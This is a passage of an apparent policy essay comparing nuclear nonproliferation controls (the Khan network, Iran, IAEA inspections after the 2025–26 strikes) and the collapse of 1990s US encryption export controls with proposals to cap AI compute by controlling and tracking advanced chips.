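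But threats may explain some of the restraint. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argued in 2014 that people underrate sanctions because they look only at the countries the United States punished. In 1976 and 1977 Congress passed laws to cut off aid to countries that traded in enrichment or reprocessing technology outside agreed rules. Miller found that countries that depended on the United States mostly did not start weapons programmes after that. The countries that did had little to lose, so sanctions against them usually failed.

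Supplier controls could also deter governments from seeking nuclear weapons. A government that expects a bomb to take fifteen expensive years, with a high risk that other countries will find out, may never begin. Historians would then count this as restraint, although the controls had influenced the decision.

### Khan's customers

The strongest evidence for supply control comes from the countries that did try to buy a bomb programme. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment company. After India's nuclear test in 1974, he copied centrifuge blueprints and took them to Pakistan. He later sold designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea. People often describe his network as a nuclear supermarket that sped up the spread of the bomb.

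Montgomery argues that the network slowed its customers down. Urenco had already abandoned the design that Khan stole, and his plans were incomplete and inaccurate. They also lacked the designers' reasons for choosing particular materials and dimensions, which an engineer would need to fix mistakes. Pakistan dropped its plans for a simpler centrifuge in favour of Khan's, but it could not make all the parts at home and had to buy parts abroad. Kemp estimates that Pakistan took six years to develop the resulting machine, while countries that designed a simple one themselves took two years on average.

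Both sides can use this figure. Pakistan's dependence on imports gave exporting governments something to block, which supports the case for supplier controls. But Pakistan depended on imports largely because it had chosen a difficult design. A country that started with a simple one would have left those governments much less to block, as Kemp's argument implies.

Libya also bought from Khan and made almost no progress. Khan said that the Libyans and Iranians lacked the infrastructure, trained staff and technical knowledge to use what he sold them. Because all his customers used the same parts, intelligence agencies that learned to recognise the parts could follow the trade. By 2000 American and British agencies knew that he was shipping equipment to Libya. In 2003 they traced one consignment from the factory to a ship, the *BBC China*, and had the ship intercepted. Libya gave up its programme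 that December. The case is not a pure success for controls, since Montgomery notes that Libya may have wanted the programme mainly as something to bargain away.

Iraq's centrifuge programme began in 1987 and floundered until several disaffected German engineers helped. According to Wood and colleagues, Iraq had built and tested a version of an old Urenco machine by the time the Gulf War began in January 1991. The war and later inspections ended the programme. Kemp accepts that Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed because the state could not run a research programme well. He also accepts that technology controls can make this weakness worse, and for that reason he does not want to abolish them.

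Researchers have also looked for a statistical link between nuclear assistance and nuclear weapons. Matthew Kroenig counted at least 14 transfers of sensitive technology, such as enrichment plants or weapon designs, between 1958 and 2002, and argued that this help makes countries more likely to get the bomb. Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that civilian nuclear cooperation also raises the chance that a country will start a weapons programme. Montgomery replies that many recipients failed, and that the states that ask for help are often the ones least able to use it. The statistics are hard to interpret because states that receive help usually want a bomb more than other states do but are worse at building one.

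Montgomery reviews work by Hymans and others suggesting that civilian regimes built around one ruler seek nuclear weapons more often than other governments but succeed less often, because they manage their programmes badly. If that is right, supplier controls may matter more than they appear to from the overall numbers. Controls made little difference in Sweden, which had the engineers to build a bomb but little reason to want one, and much more difference in Libya.

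### Pakistan and North Korea

Pakistan is the clearest case of a country whose motive for building nuclear weapons was too strong for the controls. It had lost a war to India in 1971, three years before India's nuclear test. The United States and its allies tried to block or slow Pakistan's purchases, but according to the National Security Archive, the effort was half-hearted because Washington had other Cold War priorities. Pakistan therefore shows what happened when governments applied controls weakly to a determined buyer, but it is less informative about what strict controls would have done.

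North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, used a plutonium device, so Khan's centrifuge sales did not bring that test forward, as Montgomery points out. But the country chose the better of Khan's two centrifuge designs and quickly learned to make the parts itself, probably by 2009. Intelligence agencies had received an early warning when North Korea ordered aluminium tubes of a size that suggested centrifuge use, and Montgomery thinks governments could have handled that warning better.

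In September 2008, Wood and colleagues wrote that no evidence of a North Korean enrichment plant had emerged. Two years later, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a finished one. This supports Kemp's view that determined states can make centrifuges and hide them. It also fits his explanation of restraint, since North Korea had few ties with the outside world to lose.

### Iran before the bombing

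Khan's network sold Iran its first centrifuge drawings and parts in 1987, but Iran did not test a complete cascade, a set of linked centrifuges, until April 2006. That took almost twenty years, compared with Kemp's average of two years for developing a simple machine. The comparison is rough because a cascade is more than a single machine and Iran suspended its work for part of that time under diplomatic pressure. Still, Montgomery is probably right that poor designs and second-hand parts caused much of the delay. Iran recognised that Khan's centrifuge was bad, but could not test one based on a new design until 2009. Knowledge of Khan's equipment also helped foreign governments sabotage Iran's plants, most famously with the Stuxnet computer virus.

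The delay gave diplomats time to reach a deal. In 2015 Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, to run far fewer centrifuges and to accept closer inspection. In 2014 Jenkins had used Kemp's findings to question whether Western governments should insist on deep cuts in centrifuge numbers. He reasoned that if Iran could build more in secret, its motives mattered more than its equipment. The negotiators insisted on the cuts and got them. In 2018 the United States withdrew from the agreement. Iran still had its engineers and workshops, and it went on to enrich uranium to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade.

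By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to about 60 percent. This contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven of the IAEA's significant quantities. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said it could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran chose to build them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). By then suppliers had little left to withhold, yet Iran had no known weapon. The IAEA and Western governments say that Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003, while Iran says its work has always been peaceful. Political considerations, possibly including fear of attack, probably held Iran back in the last few years.

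### What force did to inspection

Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and a Syrian reactor in 2007. Syria is not known to have rebuilt its reactor, but Iraq turned to secret enrichment. Historians still disagree about whether the 1981 raid slowed Iraq down or made it more determined.

On 13 June 2025 Israel began twelve days of strikes on Iran, and on 22 June the United States bombed three nuclear sites. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants. According to Tabnak's *Text of Rafael Grossi's report to the Board of Governors and the Security Council* (2026), the IAEA stopped its verification work when the attacks began and by the end of June had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. In July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

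Inspectors temporarily regained some access under an agreement signed in Cairo in September 2025. They visited the Bushehr power plant, a research reactor in Tehran and other undamaged sites, as Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reported. But European governments had the United Nations reimpose sanctions later that month, and in November Iran declared the agreement over. The United States and Israel began a second war on 28 February 2026, which brought more strikes on nuclear facilities. Heavy fighting wound down in April without a settlement. In September the IAEA's board voted 23 to three to refer Iran to the UN Security Council. Arab News' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* noted that the council is unlikely to act because Russia and China voted against the referral and can veto any measure there.

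The IAEA reported on 13 November 2026 that its inspectors had made only two visits in the previous three months, both to Bushehr. They could not verify the location or condition of Iran's 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, or of a further 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Under the agency's guidelines, inspectors should check the highly enriched material every month, but they had not done so for seventeen months.

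Iran also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan in 2025, but no inspector has ever seen it. The IAEA had planned to inspect it on 13 June, the day the bombing began. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reported that the agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds any nuclear material.

The agency could no longer rule out that Iran had diverted material, which is different from having evidence that it had. Grossi said in June 2026 that most people thought the highly enriched uranium was still near Isfahan. In November, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Grossi*, he said the agency could not tell where it was or what had happened to it.

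The strikes therefore reduced Iran's ability to enrich uranium and also ended most outside knowledge of what it still had. Before June 2025, inspectors were at Iranian sites almost every day. Iran now says they cannot return without a wider political settlement. It accuses the United States and Israel of using the IAEA's legal authority as cover for attacks, and The Business Times points out that military action followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months. Even if Iran is using this as an excuse, any state that expects inspectors' findings to lead to air strikes has a reason to keep them out, and anyone who proposes to enforce a compute cap with military force would face the same problem.

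### Separating the causes

The number of states that get nuclear weapons equals the number that try multiplied by the share that succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 states might want a bomb. If eight try and half succeed, there will be four new nuclear powers. The result is the same if all 40 try and a tenth succeed. In the first case restraint kept most of the states from getting a bomb, and in the second supply control did. The real record looks more like the first, since most capable states never made a serious attempt. That favours Kemp, but only to the extent that the controls did not influence states' decisions not to try.

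The United States often used its alliances, its supply of nuclear fuel and threats together to press the same country. It did so with South Korea, which gave up its reprocessing plant in 1976. Historians can show that American pressure mattered in such cases, but they cannot know what would have happened without the export controls or without the alliance.

None of these cases shows supply control alone stopping a state with good engineers and a strong reason to want the bomb. Pakistan and North Korea built nuclear weapons, and Iran came close enough that its enemies used force. The delays from supply control were still valuable because they lasted for years and, in Iran's case, gave governments time to negotiate limits that held for a while.

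Restraint would probably do less to support a compute cap than it did to limit nuclear weapons. A country that felt safe gained little from a nuclear weapon and could lose allies and trade by building one. More capable AI systems bring in revenue, so companies and governments have a reason to train them even without a security threat. A compute cap would therefore have to depend more on chip supply controls than nuclear limits depended on fissile material controls, unless governments came to fear the most powerful systems enough to hold back by choice.

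## How export controls on encryption came apart

When the US government tried to keep strong encryption from foreign users, it could only restrict the sale of finished products, because encryption had no equivalent of fissile material to withhold. By the 1990s most of those products were software. The restrictions caused little trouble while hardly anyone outside government wanted encryption, but once business began moving onto the internet, the government gave up most of them in about four years.

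### Open research and the munitions list

Until the 1970s, governments did almost all serious work on ciphers. In 1977 the United States adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher with a 56-bit key, to protect unclassified federal data. IBM had designed it, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had modified it. The government published the standard so that companies could build products to it, which let engineers in any other country do the same.

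At about the same time, academics invented public-key cryptography. With older ciphers, the sender and receiver had to agree on a secret key in advance. An army can send keys by courier, but a shop and a customer who have never met cannot. In a public-key system, each user publishes one key and keeps a matching one private. Anyone can scramble a message with the published key, but only the private key will unscramble it. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University described the idea in 1976. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT found a practical method, known as RSA, the following year. Software normally uses such a method to share a new key for a faster, conventional cipher.

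GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, had discovered essentially the same methods a few years earlier and kept them secret until 1997. Its secrecy did not stop the Americans from working them out independently.

Vermeer recounts that the NSA tried and failed to persuade the National Science Foundation, which had funded some of the academics, to stop paying for cryptography research. In 1977 an NSA employee warned a professional society of engineers that a planned symposium might break the arms export rules. The story reached the press, and Congress held hearings. In 1979 the agency began to discuss the problem publicly, and for a time academics accepted that it had a legitimate reason to review some research.

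The government had more power over exports. Under the Arms Export Control Act, the State Department licensed foreign sales of everything on the US Munitions List, which included tanks, missiles, and, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*, encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits. The limit did not apply to domestic sales. But most companies did not want the expense of making separate domestic and foreign versions, so officials could also use the export rules to influence what Americans bought, as the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* explains.

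### How much each bit adds

Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so trying every 56-bit key takes 2^16, or 65,536, times as long as trying every 40-bit key. Trying every 128-bit key takes 2^72, or about 4.7 × 10^21, times as long again. The table shows how long a full search would take at 88.8 billion keys a second, the speed of a code-breaking machine that a civil liberties group built in 1998. On average, finding the key takes half that time.

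| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 9.4 days |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10^19 | 6.6 years |
| 90 bits | 1.2 × 10^27 | 440 million years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.2 × 10^20 years |

A billion such machines working together would still need about 120 billion years to try every 128-bit key. In January 1996, seven cryptographers recommended 90-bit keys for protection against major governments for the foreseeable future, according to Clayton's *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys*. The usual US export limit at the time was 40 bits.

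Longer keys make encryption much harder to break while adding almost no work for the user. The export version of Netscape's early web encryption used a 128-bit key but sent 88 of the bits unencrypted, so only 40 were secret. The strong version needed no better computer, and an Australian programmer later gave away a tool called Fortify that turned the export version of the browser into the strong one. Reactor fuel, by contrast, needs further enrichment in a centrifuge plant before anyone can use it in a bomb.

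### PGP and the Clipper chip

In June 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that let anyone with a home computer encrypt email with public keys. Other people posted it on the internet, and copies soon spread abroad. Volunteers in Europe and New Zealand did much of the work on the next major version, released in 1992, which used a 128-bit cipher from Switzerland.

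The US Customs Service began investigating Zimmermann in 1993 for exporting munitions without a licence. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him or explaining why. During the investigation, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a printed book, which the export rules did not cover. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a later version and turned it back into working software.

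The Clinton administration tried to offer strong encryption that it could still decrypt. In April 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, intended mainly for telephones, which used a secret cipher with an 80-bit key. Under an arrangement called key escrow, two government bodies would each hold half of each chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves. Later schemes that let companies or other outsiders hold the keys became known as key recovery.

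In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could encrypt messages with the Clipper chip while bypassing its key escrow. The chip checked that each message carried the data investigators would need, but it relied on a 16-bit checksum with only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try fake data until the chip accepted some. Few people wanted the chip even without this flaw. Foreign customers in particular had little reason to buy a telephone whose keys the US government held, and because Clipper was voluntary, anyone with something to hide could use PGP instead.

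### The failed bargain of 1996

Congress asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to study the problem. The council's committee, chaired by former deputy secretary of state Kenneth Dam, reported in 1996 that wide use of encryption was inevitable in the long run and would do more good than harm. It advised the government to allow exports of DES and to relax the controls gradually without abolishing them (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999, *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*). Most of the committee's members had security clearances, so officials could not easily dismiss the report by saying that critics of the controls didn't know the secret facts. Vermeer regards the report as the beginning of the end for the controls.

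In November 1996 President Bill Clinton signed Executive Order 13026, which moved civilian encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department. Commerce handles dual-use goods, which are commercial products that also have military uses (Cremean 2025, *AI Export Controls*). Under the rules that followed, companies could export products with 56-bit keys for two years if they submitted plans to develop products with key recovery. They could export products that already had key recovery regardless of key length.

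Clinton also declared in the order that exporting encryption could harm national security even where foreigners could buy comparable products elsewhere. Normally an American exporter could ask Commerce to lift a control on the grounds that foreign companies already sold the same thing. Under the order, encryption exporters could no longer make that argument.

The administration was offering 56-bit exports as a concession, so the value of the bargain depended on how long 56-bit keys would remain safe.

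### Breaking the keys in public

Amateurs had already broken 40-bit keys. In August 1995 about 200 people on the internet found the key to a single encrypted web session in 32 hours. In January 1997 RSA Data Security, which sold encryption software, offered prizes for breaking keys of various lengths. Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found the 40-bit key the same day and announced it on a mailing list in *Last nail for US crypto export policy?* (Goldberg, 1997). The hidden message read "This is why you should use a longer key", according to The Independent's *Security fears give hackers an easy ride in US*. Goldberg used about 250 idle university workstations, which together tested 100 billion keys an hour, and finished in three and a half hours. Stewart (1997) replied on the list that Goldberg had been a little lucky, since he had needed to test only about a third of the possible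 keys.

A group called DESCHALL, led by Rocke Verser, Matt Curtin and Justin Dolske, found the 56-bit DES key in June. Its program tested keys whenever a volunteer's computer was idle. A central server handed out blocks of keys and recorded which ones the volunteers had ruled out. For most of the project, this server was an old personal computer on a dial-up connection. As many as 14,000 machines took part in a single day. Curtin and Dolske (1998) say in *A Brute Force Search of DES Keyspace* that the search took about three months and cost essentially nothing, because the computers were already there. The group was worried about the export rules, so it let only people in the United States and Canada download the program.

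Officials could still argue that a search needing thousands of volunteers and several months did not threaten ordinary messages. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US civil liberties group, set out to disprove this by building a machine that connected an ordinary personal computer to a large array of custom chips. In July 1998 the machine found a DES key in 56 hours, and EFF put the total cost at less than $250,000. Most of that was one-time spending on research and design, according to Rambus' *DES Key Search*, so a second machine would have cost much less.

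| Date | Key | Who found it | Time | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1997 | 40 bits | Goldberg | 3.5 hours | About 250 workstations |
| February 1997 | 48 bits | Swiss-led volunteers | 13 days | Up to 5,000 computers at once |
| June 1997 | 56 bits (DES) | DESCHALL | About 3 months | Up to 14,000 computers in a day |
| February 1998 | 56 bits (DES) | distributed.net volunteers | 39 days | Tens of thousands of computers |
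| July 1998 | 56 bits (DES) | EFF | 56 hours | One machine costing under $250,000 |
| January 1999 | 56 bits (DES) | EFF and distributed.net | About 22 hours | EFF's machine and volunteers' computers |

The times make progress look faster than it was because they depend partly on luck. By Clayton's figures, EFF's machine had tried about a quarter of the possible keys when it succeeded, while the volunteers in February 1998 had tried 88 per cent. Allowing for this, EFF's machine was about five times as fast as the volunteers' whole network.

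Specialists were not surprised when a machine broke DES in July 1998. Diffie and Hellman had estimated in 1977 that a $20 million machine could find one DES key a day. In 1993 Michael Wiener, a Canadian cryptographer, published a design for a $1 million machine that would take three and a half hours. But US officials had been telling the public that breaking one DES message would take months on a network of computers worth millions of dollars, and after July 1998 they could no longer say so. The 1998 machine would also have found any 40-bit key within 12 seconds.

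EFF published the full design in a book so that others could copy it. The book came out only on paper because posting the same pages online might have been a crime under the export rules.

Longer keys were still impractical to break. The volunteers of distributed.net next took 1,757 days to find a 64-bit key, finishing in July 2002, according to their page *Project RC5*. The obvious remedy for buyers who read about the DES machine was therefore a longer key, but American companies could not freely sell them products that used one.

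### Foreign companies fill the gap

By May 1999, Hoffman and colleagues, a team from George Washington University and the software company Network Associates, had identified 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. Britain led with 139, followed by Germany with 104. At least 167 of the products used ciphers stronger than DES. The team also found 512 foreign companies that made or distributed encryption products. The previous count, from December 1997, was 656 products, and the team added the other 149 in three weeks of searching.

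The team's evidence has limits. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry group campaigning against the controls, paid for part of the work, and Network Associates itself sold encryption. The team did not count users, so a program with a dozen customers counted as much as one with a million. Only about a fifth of the products definitely offered more than DES. Still, it is hard to dispute the basic finding that foreign buyers had plenty of places to get strong encryption. On average, the team found foreign products as good as American ones.

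Some foreign companies owed part of their business to the American rules. Brokat, a German firm founded in 1994, sold strong encryption to banks whose customers had export versions of American browsers. A US advisory committee, quoted by Hoffman and colleagues, said Brokat had won half of the European internet banking market, although encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue. Companies in Ireland, Finland and Estonia said in their advertising that American products were weak or might contain back doors. In January 1999 an Indian defence research body warned that exported American products were too weak to rely on.

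American companies also found ways around the rules. Some funded or bought foreign encryption firms and kept the engineers abroad so that the products could ship from countries with looser controls.

In 2016 Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar repeated the survey, this time to test whether one country could force back doors into encryption. Their paper, *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, found 865 products from 55 countries, 546 of them from outside the United States. Of these foreign products, 44 per cent were free and 34 per cent were open source, meaning that anyone could read and reuse the code. When the anonymous developers of TrueCrypt, a popular encryption program, abandoned it in 2014, programmers in France, Germany and Tanzania continued it as three separate projects.

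The drop from 805 foreign products to 546 does not mean that supply shrank, because both teams described their counts as lower bounds and very few products appear in both. Schneier and colleagues also say the 1999 survey showed that the controls did nothing to reduce the availability of encryption. Hoffman and colleagues did not claim that much, and a count of products could not prove it, because nobody knows how many there would have been without the controls. The controls may even have increased the number of foreign products by keeping American competitors out.

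### Code as speech

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. In the early 1990s the State Department told him he needed an arms export licence. He sued in 1995 with support from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, arguing that source code is speech and that the government was making him ask permission to speak.

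A federal judge agreed with him in 1996, and in May 1999 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld her ruling by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, and that the rules gave officials too much freedom to refuse a licence. Their decision covered only source code, not the compiled programs that companies sell. That September the court withdrew the decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government changed its rules before the rehearing.

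Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. He lost in the trial court in 1998. In April 2000, the Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals held that the First Amendment protects source code, reversed the decision, and sent the case back for the trial court to consider the new rules.

The government won another early case. The State Department had let Philip Karn, an engineer, export a textbook containing printed source code, but not a floppy disk with the same code. A federal judge upheld this distinction in 1996. The courts therefore disagreed from 1996 onwards, and no final judgment struck down the controls.

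### The retreat, 1998 to 2000

The government relaxed the controls in stages. In 1998 it stopped requiring exporters of 56-bit products to plan for key recovery. It also allowed exports of stronger products to banks, insurers, health organisations and online merchants in many countries.

The United States also tried to get other exporters to adopt similar limits. In December 1998 the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement on exports of arms and dual-use goods, removed controls on all products with keys of up to 56 bits and mass-market products with keys of up to 64. Mass-market software had previously been exempt whatever its key length, so the agreement tightened the rules for mass-market software with longer keys. *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999), a survey by the Global Internet Liberty Campaign, a coalition of civil liberties groups, warned that the agreement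 might undo some earlier liberalisation.

Wassenaar members did not stay united on encryption. Each applies the agreement through its own laws, and software that anyone could copy freely remained exempt. In January 1999 France, until then one of the strictest countries in Europe, announced that it would allow 128-bit encryption. In June Germany declared that it would not restrict the use of encryption at home and that it wanted its industry to compete abroad.

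The administration was also losing control of Congress. More than half of the House had signed on to a bill to relax the controls, and the Senate Commerce Committee had approved its own bill, though neither became law. Congress heard Hoffman and colleagues' findings in testimony on 10 June, and George Washington University's *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products* says the survey arguably led to changes in the rules.

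On 16 September 1999 the White House announced that it would give up most of the controls, and the new rule came into force on 14 January 2000. After a single technical review, a company could sell consumer products with keys of any length to any country except a few under embargo. Programmers could post open-source code on the internet if they notified the government. According to the *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) of the Commerce Department's export bureau, the government still reviewed products before sale, required reporting, and could examine sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and military organisations.

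### Why the controls ended when they did

The controls could not keep strong encryption from people who badly wanted it, because it was easy to copy and required no scarce input. In the 1990s the United States also limited exports of its fastest computers, but PGP ran on an ordinary one. These facts do not explain why the controls lasted almost nine more years after PGP was available abroad in 1991.

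Foreign supply alone does not explain the timing either. The surveys that Hoffman and colleagues updated had begun in 1993, and a software executive presented the results to Congress in 1993 and 1994. Clinton responded in 1996 by ruling such evidence out. A joint study by the Commerce Department and the NSA that year found that American software still dominated world markets, although the controls might have discouraged companies from improving their security. Officials could tolerate foreign products as long as they took few sales from American companies.

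Online commerce explains the timing better. Netscape released its browser in 1994, and by the late 1990s banks and shops in many countries needed encryption that customers would trust. The government relaxed the rules first for the businesses that needed encryption most, such as banks, and later for everyone. Commerce also made foreign supply matter more, since a bank that chose Brokat's encryption might buy the rest of its software from Brokat too.

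How much American industry lost is uncertain. Lewis's *H200*, an opinion piece against today's chip controls, says without giving figures that foreign companies were displacing American software makers until the controls ended, after which the Americans came to dominate. That recovery suggests that any damage to sales was mostly temporary. But a company deciding whom to lobby in 1999 could not know that, and fear of permanent loss was probably enough to motivate it.

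The courts probably mattered less than people who remember the Bernstein case tend to assume. The White House announced its retreat four months after the Ninth Circuit's decision, so the case may well have sped it up. But the decision covered only source code, while the new rule also freed the compiled products that made up most of the trade. The case explains the rule's lenient treatment of open-source code better than it explains the rest of the rule.

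The evidence suggests that free copying and commercial need together ended the controls. Copying had made them useless against determined users by the early 1990s. The growth of internet commerce then made applying them to everyone else more damaging, until neither Congress nor the administration wanted to accept the damage. Because the internet both made copying easier and created this commerce, historians cannot say how long the controls would have lasted against either one alone.

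### What the controls delayed

People who think the controls partly succeeded can point to ordinary users. Few people install special software to protect their email. They use whatever comes with the computer, and for most of the 1990s that was weak encryption or none. As late as 1999, the export versions of the two leading browsers, Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer, were still limited to 40-bit keys for most purposes. Many Americans used these versions too, because they had to fill in a form proving where they lived to get the strong one.

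The controls did not stop determined users, but they may have worked fairly well if the NSA's aim was to keep most of the world's traffic easy to read for a few more years. Outsiders cannot measure the benefit because the agency does not publish what it learned from messages encrypted with 40-bit keys.

The controls caused only part of the delay. In 2015, fifteen years after the rule changed, Firefox users still loaded fewer than half of their web pages over encrypted connections. Cost, inconvenience and lack of interest also slowed the adoption of encryption, and would have done so in the 1990s without any export rules. The controls by themselves perhaps account for about five years of weak encryption in browsers.

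Companies still need a licence for certain sales, and the makers of some encryption products must submit them for classification or file yearly reports. Export law can also still apply to software, as the 2026 order on Anthropic's models showed. But the remaining encryption rules mainly help the government track who is selling what, and they no longer keep strong encryption from ordinary foreign customers.

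### Weak keys that outlived the rules

Web servers in the 1990s had to support weak encryption alongside strong to serve customers with export versions of browsers. When the rules changed, many programmers left the weak options in place, which seemed harmless because a modern browser would never request them.

In March 2015 researchers announced a flaw called FREAK. An attacker who controlled part of the network could trick many browsers and servers into using an export-grade 512-bit RSA key without either side noticing. RSA keys have to be much longer than those of ordinary ciphers because there are faster ways to break them than trying every possible value. By Clayton's figures, breaking the first 512-bit RSA key in 1999 took about seven months and nearly 300 computers. In 2015 the researchers broke one in about seven hours with roughly $100 of rented computing. When they disclosed the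 attack, more than a third of websites with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable, including those of the White House, the FBI and the NSA.

Two months later another group announced Logjam, a similar flaw in Diffie and Hellman's method for agreeing on keys. It affected about 8 per cent of the million most popular websites. Most of these shared the same 512-bit number, so an attacker could do a week of calculation once and then break each connection in about a minute. Browser makers and website owners fixed both flaws by removing the old options. There is no public evidence that anyone used either flaw in a real attack, although a careful spy would have left little trace.

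Weakened ciphers were also used outside the web. Vermeer notes that researchers in 2023 linked export-grade encryption to flaws in TETRA, a European radio standard that police and other emergency services use in many countries. One of its ciphers had an official key length of 80 bits, but a hidden step in the design cut it to 32, leaving about 4.3 billion possible keys. EFF's machine could have tried them all in a twentieth of a second.

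## The case that AI chips can be controlled like fissile material

Unlike encryption software, leading AI models depend on scarce hardware, and some researchers argue that governments could count and track AI chips much as inspectors count and track uranium.

Sastry and colleagues compare the production of nuclear material with that of AI models in an appendix to their paper. Miners dig up uranium ore, mills concentrate it into a powder called yellowcake, and enrichment plants turn that into material for reactors or weapons. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train models that may or may not be dangerous. Both processes are long, difficult and expensive, so governments have time to notice them and places to monitor.

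Proponents acknowledge that the comparison is inexact, because uranium is the material being processed, while a chip does the processing. A chip is therefore more like a centrifuge, and a data centre more like an enrichment plant. A bomb also uses up its material, but a chip that has finished one training run can start another. Inspectors would have to check what the chips are doing as well as how many there are.

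People who accept the comparison use it for different purposes. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states that an international AI agency had found to comply with its safeguards. He thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies, without China. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium so that terrorists and small pariah states cannot get them. They expect the great powers to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage rival AI projects.

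Both plans would deny chips to outsiders. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) instead contains a draft treaty that would bind the United States and China first. The two countries would limit their own training runs, check each other and press other states to join. It is the only one of the three plans built around a compute cap. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California non-profit whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with current methods would cause human extinction.

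### A narrow supply chain

Nvidia designs most AI chips but does not manufacture them. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90 per cent of the 2025 market for the most advanced logic chips, the processors that do the calculations. Most AI chips used versions of a single TSMC manufacturing process, which probably only two or three plants could run. TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

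An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that can feed it data fast enough. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States made nearly all of it in 2025. The last major step is advanced packaging, which joins the processor and the memory on a shared base. TSMC did most of this for Nvidia too.

Belfield compares the chip supply chain with the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list, each of which has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Many steps in the chip supply chain have between one and three, all in the United States or countries friendly to it. The comparison slightly overstates how much easier chips are to control, because the nuclear list includes machine tools and alloys that ordinary industry buys. But 15 states have significant enrichment or reprocessing plants, while no state could currently make a leading AI chip alone.

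A secret factory for such chips looks infeasible today. An EUV machine produces light by hitting droplets of molten tin with a laser about 50,000 times a second. Air and glass would absorb this light, so it has to travel through a vacuum between extremely precise mirrors. ASML took about two decades to make this work commercially. A secret builder would have to copy the machine or obtain several without ASML noticing. They would also have to make or secretly obtain memory, packaging and many specialised materials.

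Belfield points out that the AI chip supply chain took decades and trillions of dollars to build. Kemp's centrifuge plant, by contrast, would fit in a school cafeteria. Belfield adds that several companies in the chain still have near-monopolies and high profits, although others have tried to compete. This is good evidence that the chain is hard to replicate, because those competitors could hire openly and buy from anyone.

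The argument is weaker for less advanced chips. China has its own growing supply chain, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, and its factories make AI chips with older lithography machines. Those factories are not secret, but they show that a state can make AI chips without ASML's best machines. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, warns that production may stay this concentrated for only about as long as engineers would need to develop and widely deploy the more advanced chip controls.

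### From the factory to the data centre

Under the draft treaty, monitoring would start at the factories that make memory and processors and continue through packaging, testing and assembly. Any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The nearest nuclear counterpart is the reporting on mines and centrifuge parts under the Additional Protocol.

Scher and colleagues also cite the 1987 US–Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles. For 13 years, it let inspectors stationed at the gates of former missile factories weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles that came out. A chip's function is harder to judge from the outside than a missile's, but current AI chips are distinctive because they have large amounts of high-bandwidth memory.

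Taiwan makes most of these chips, but most governments do not recognise it as a state, so it might be unable to join the treaty. It is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

The next step is a register, the counterpart of a state's declaration to the IAEA. Belfield thinks the register could begin with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Each chip would have a unique identifier, and each holder would be responsible for it until the next holder took over. If chips disappeared, officials would start their inquiry with the last recorded holder.

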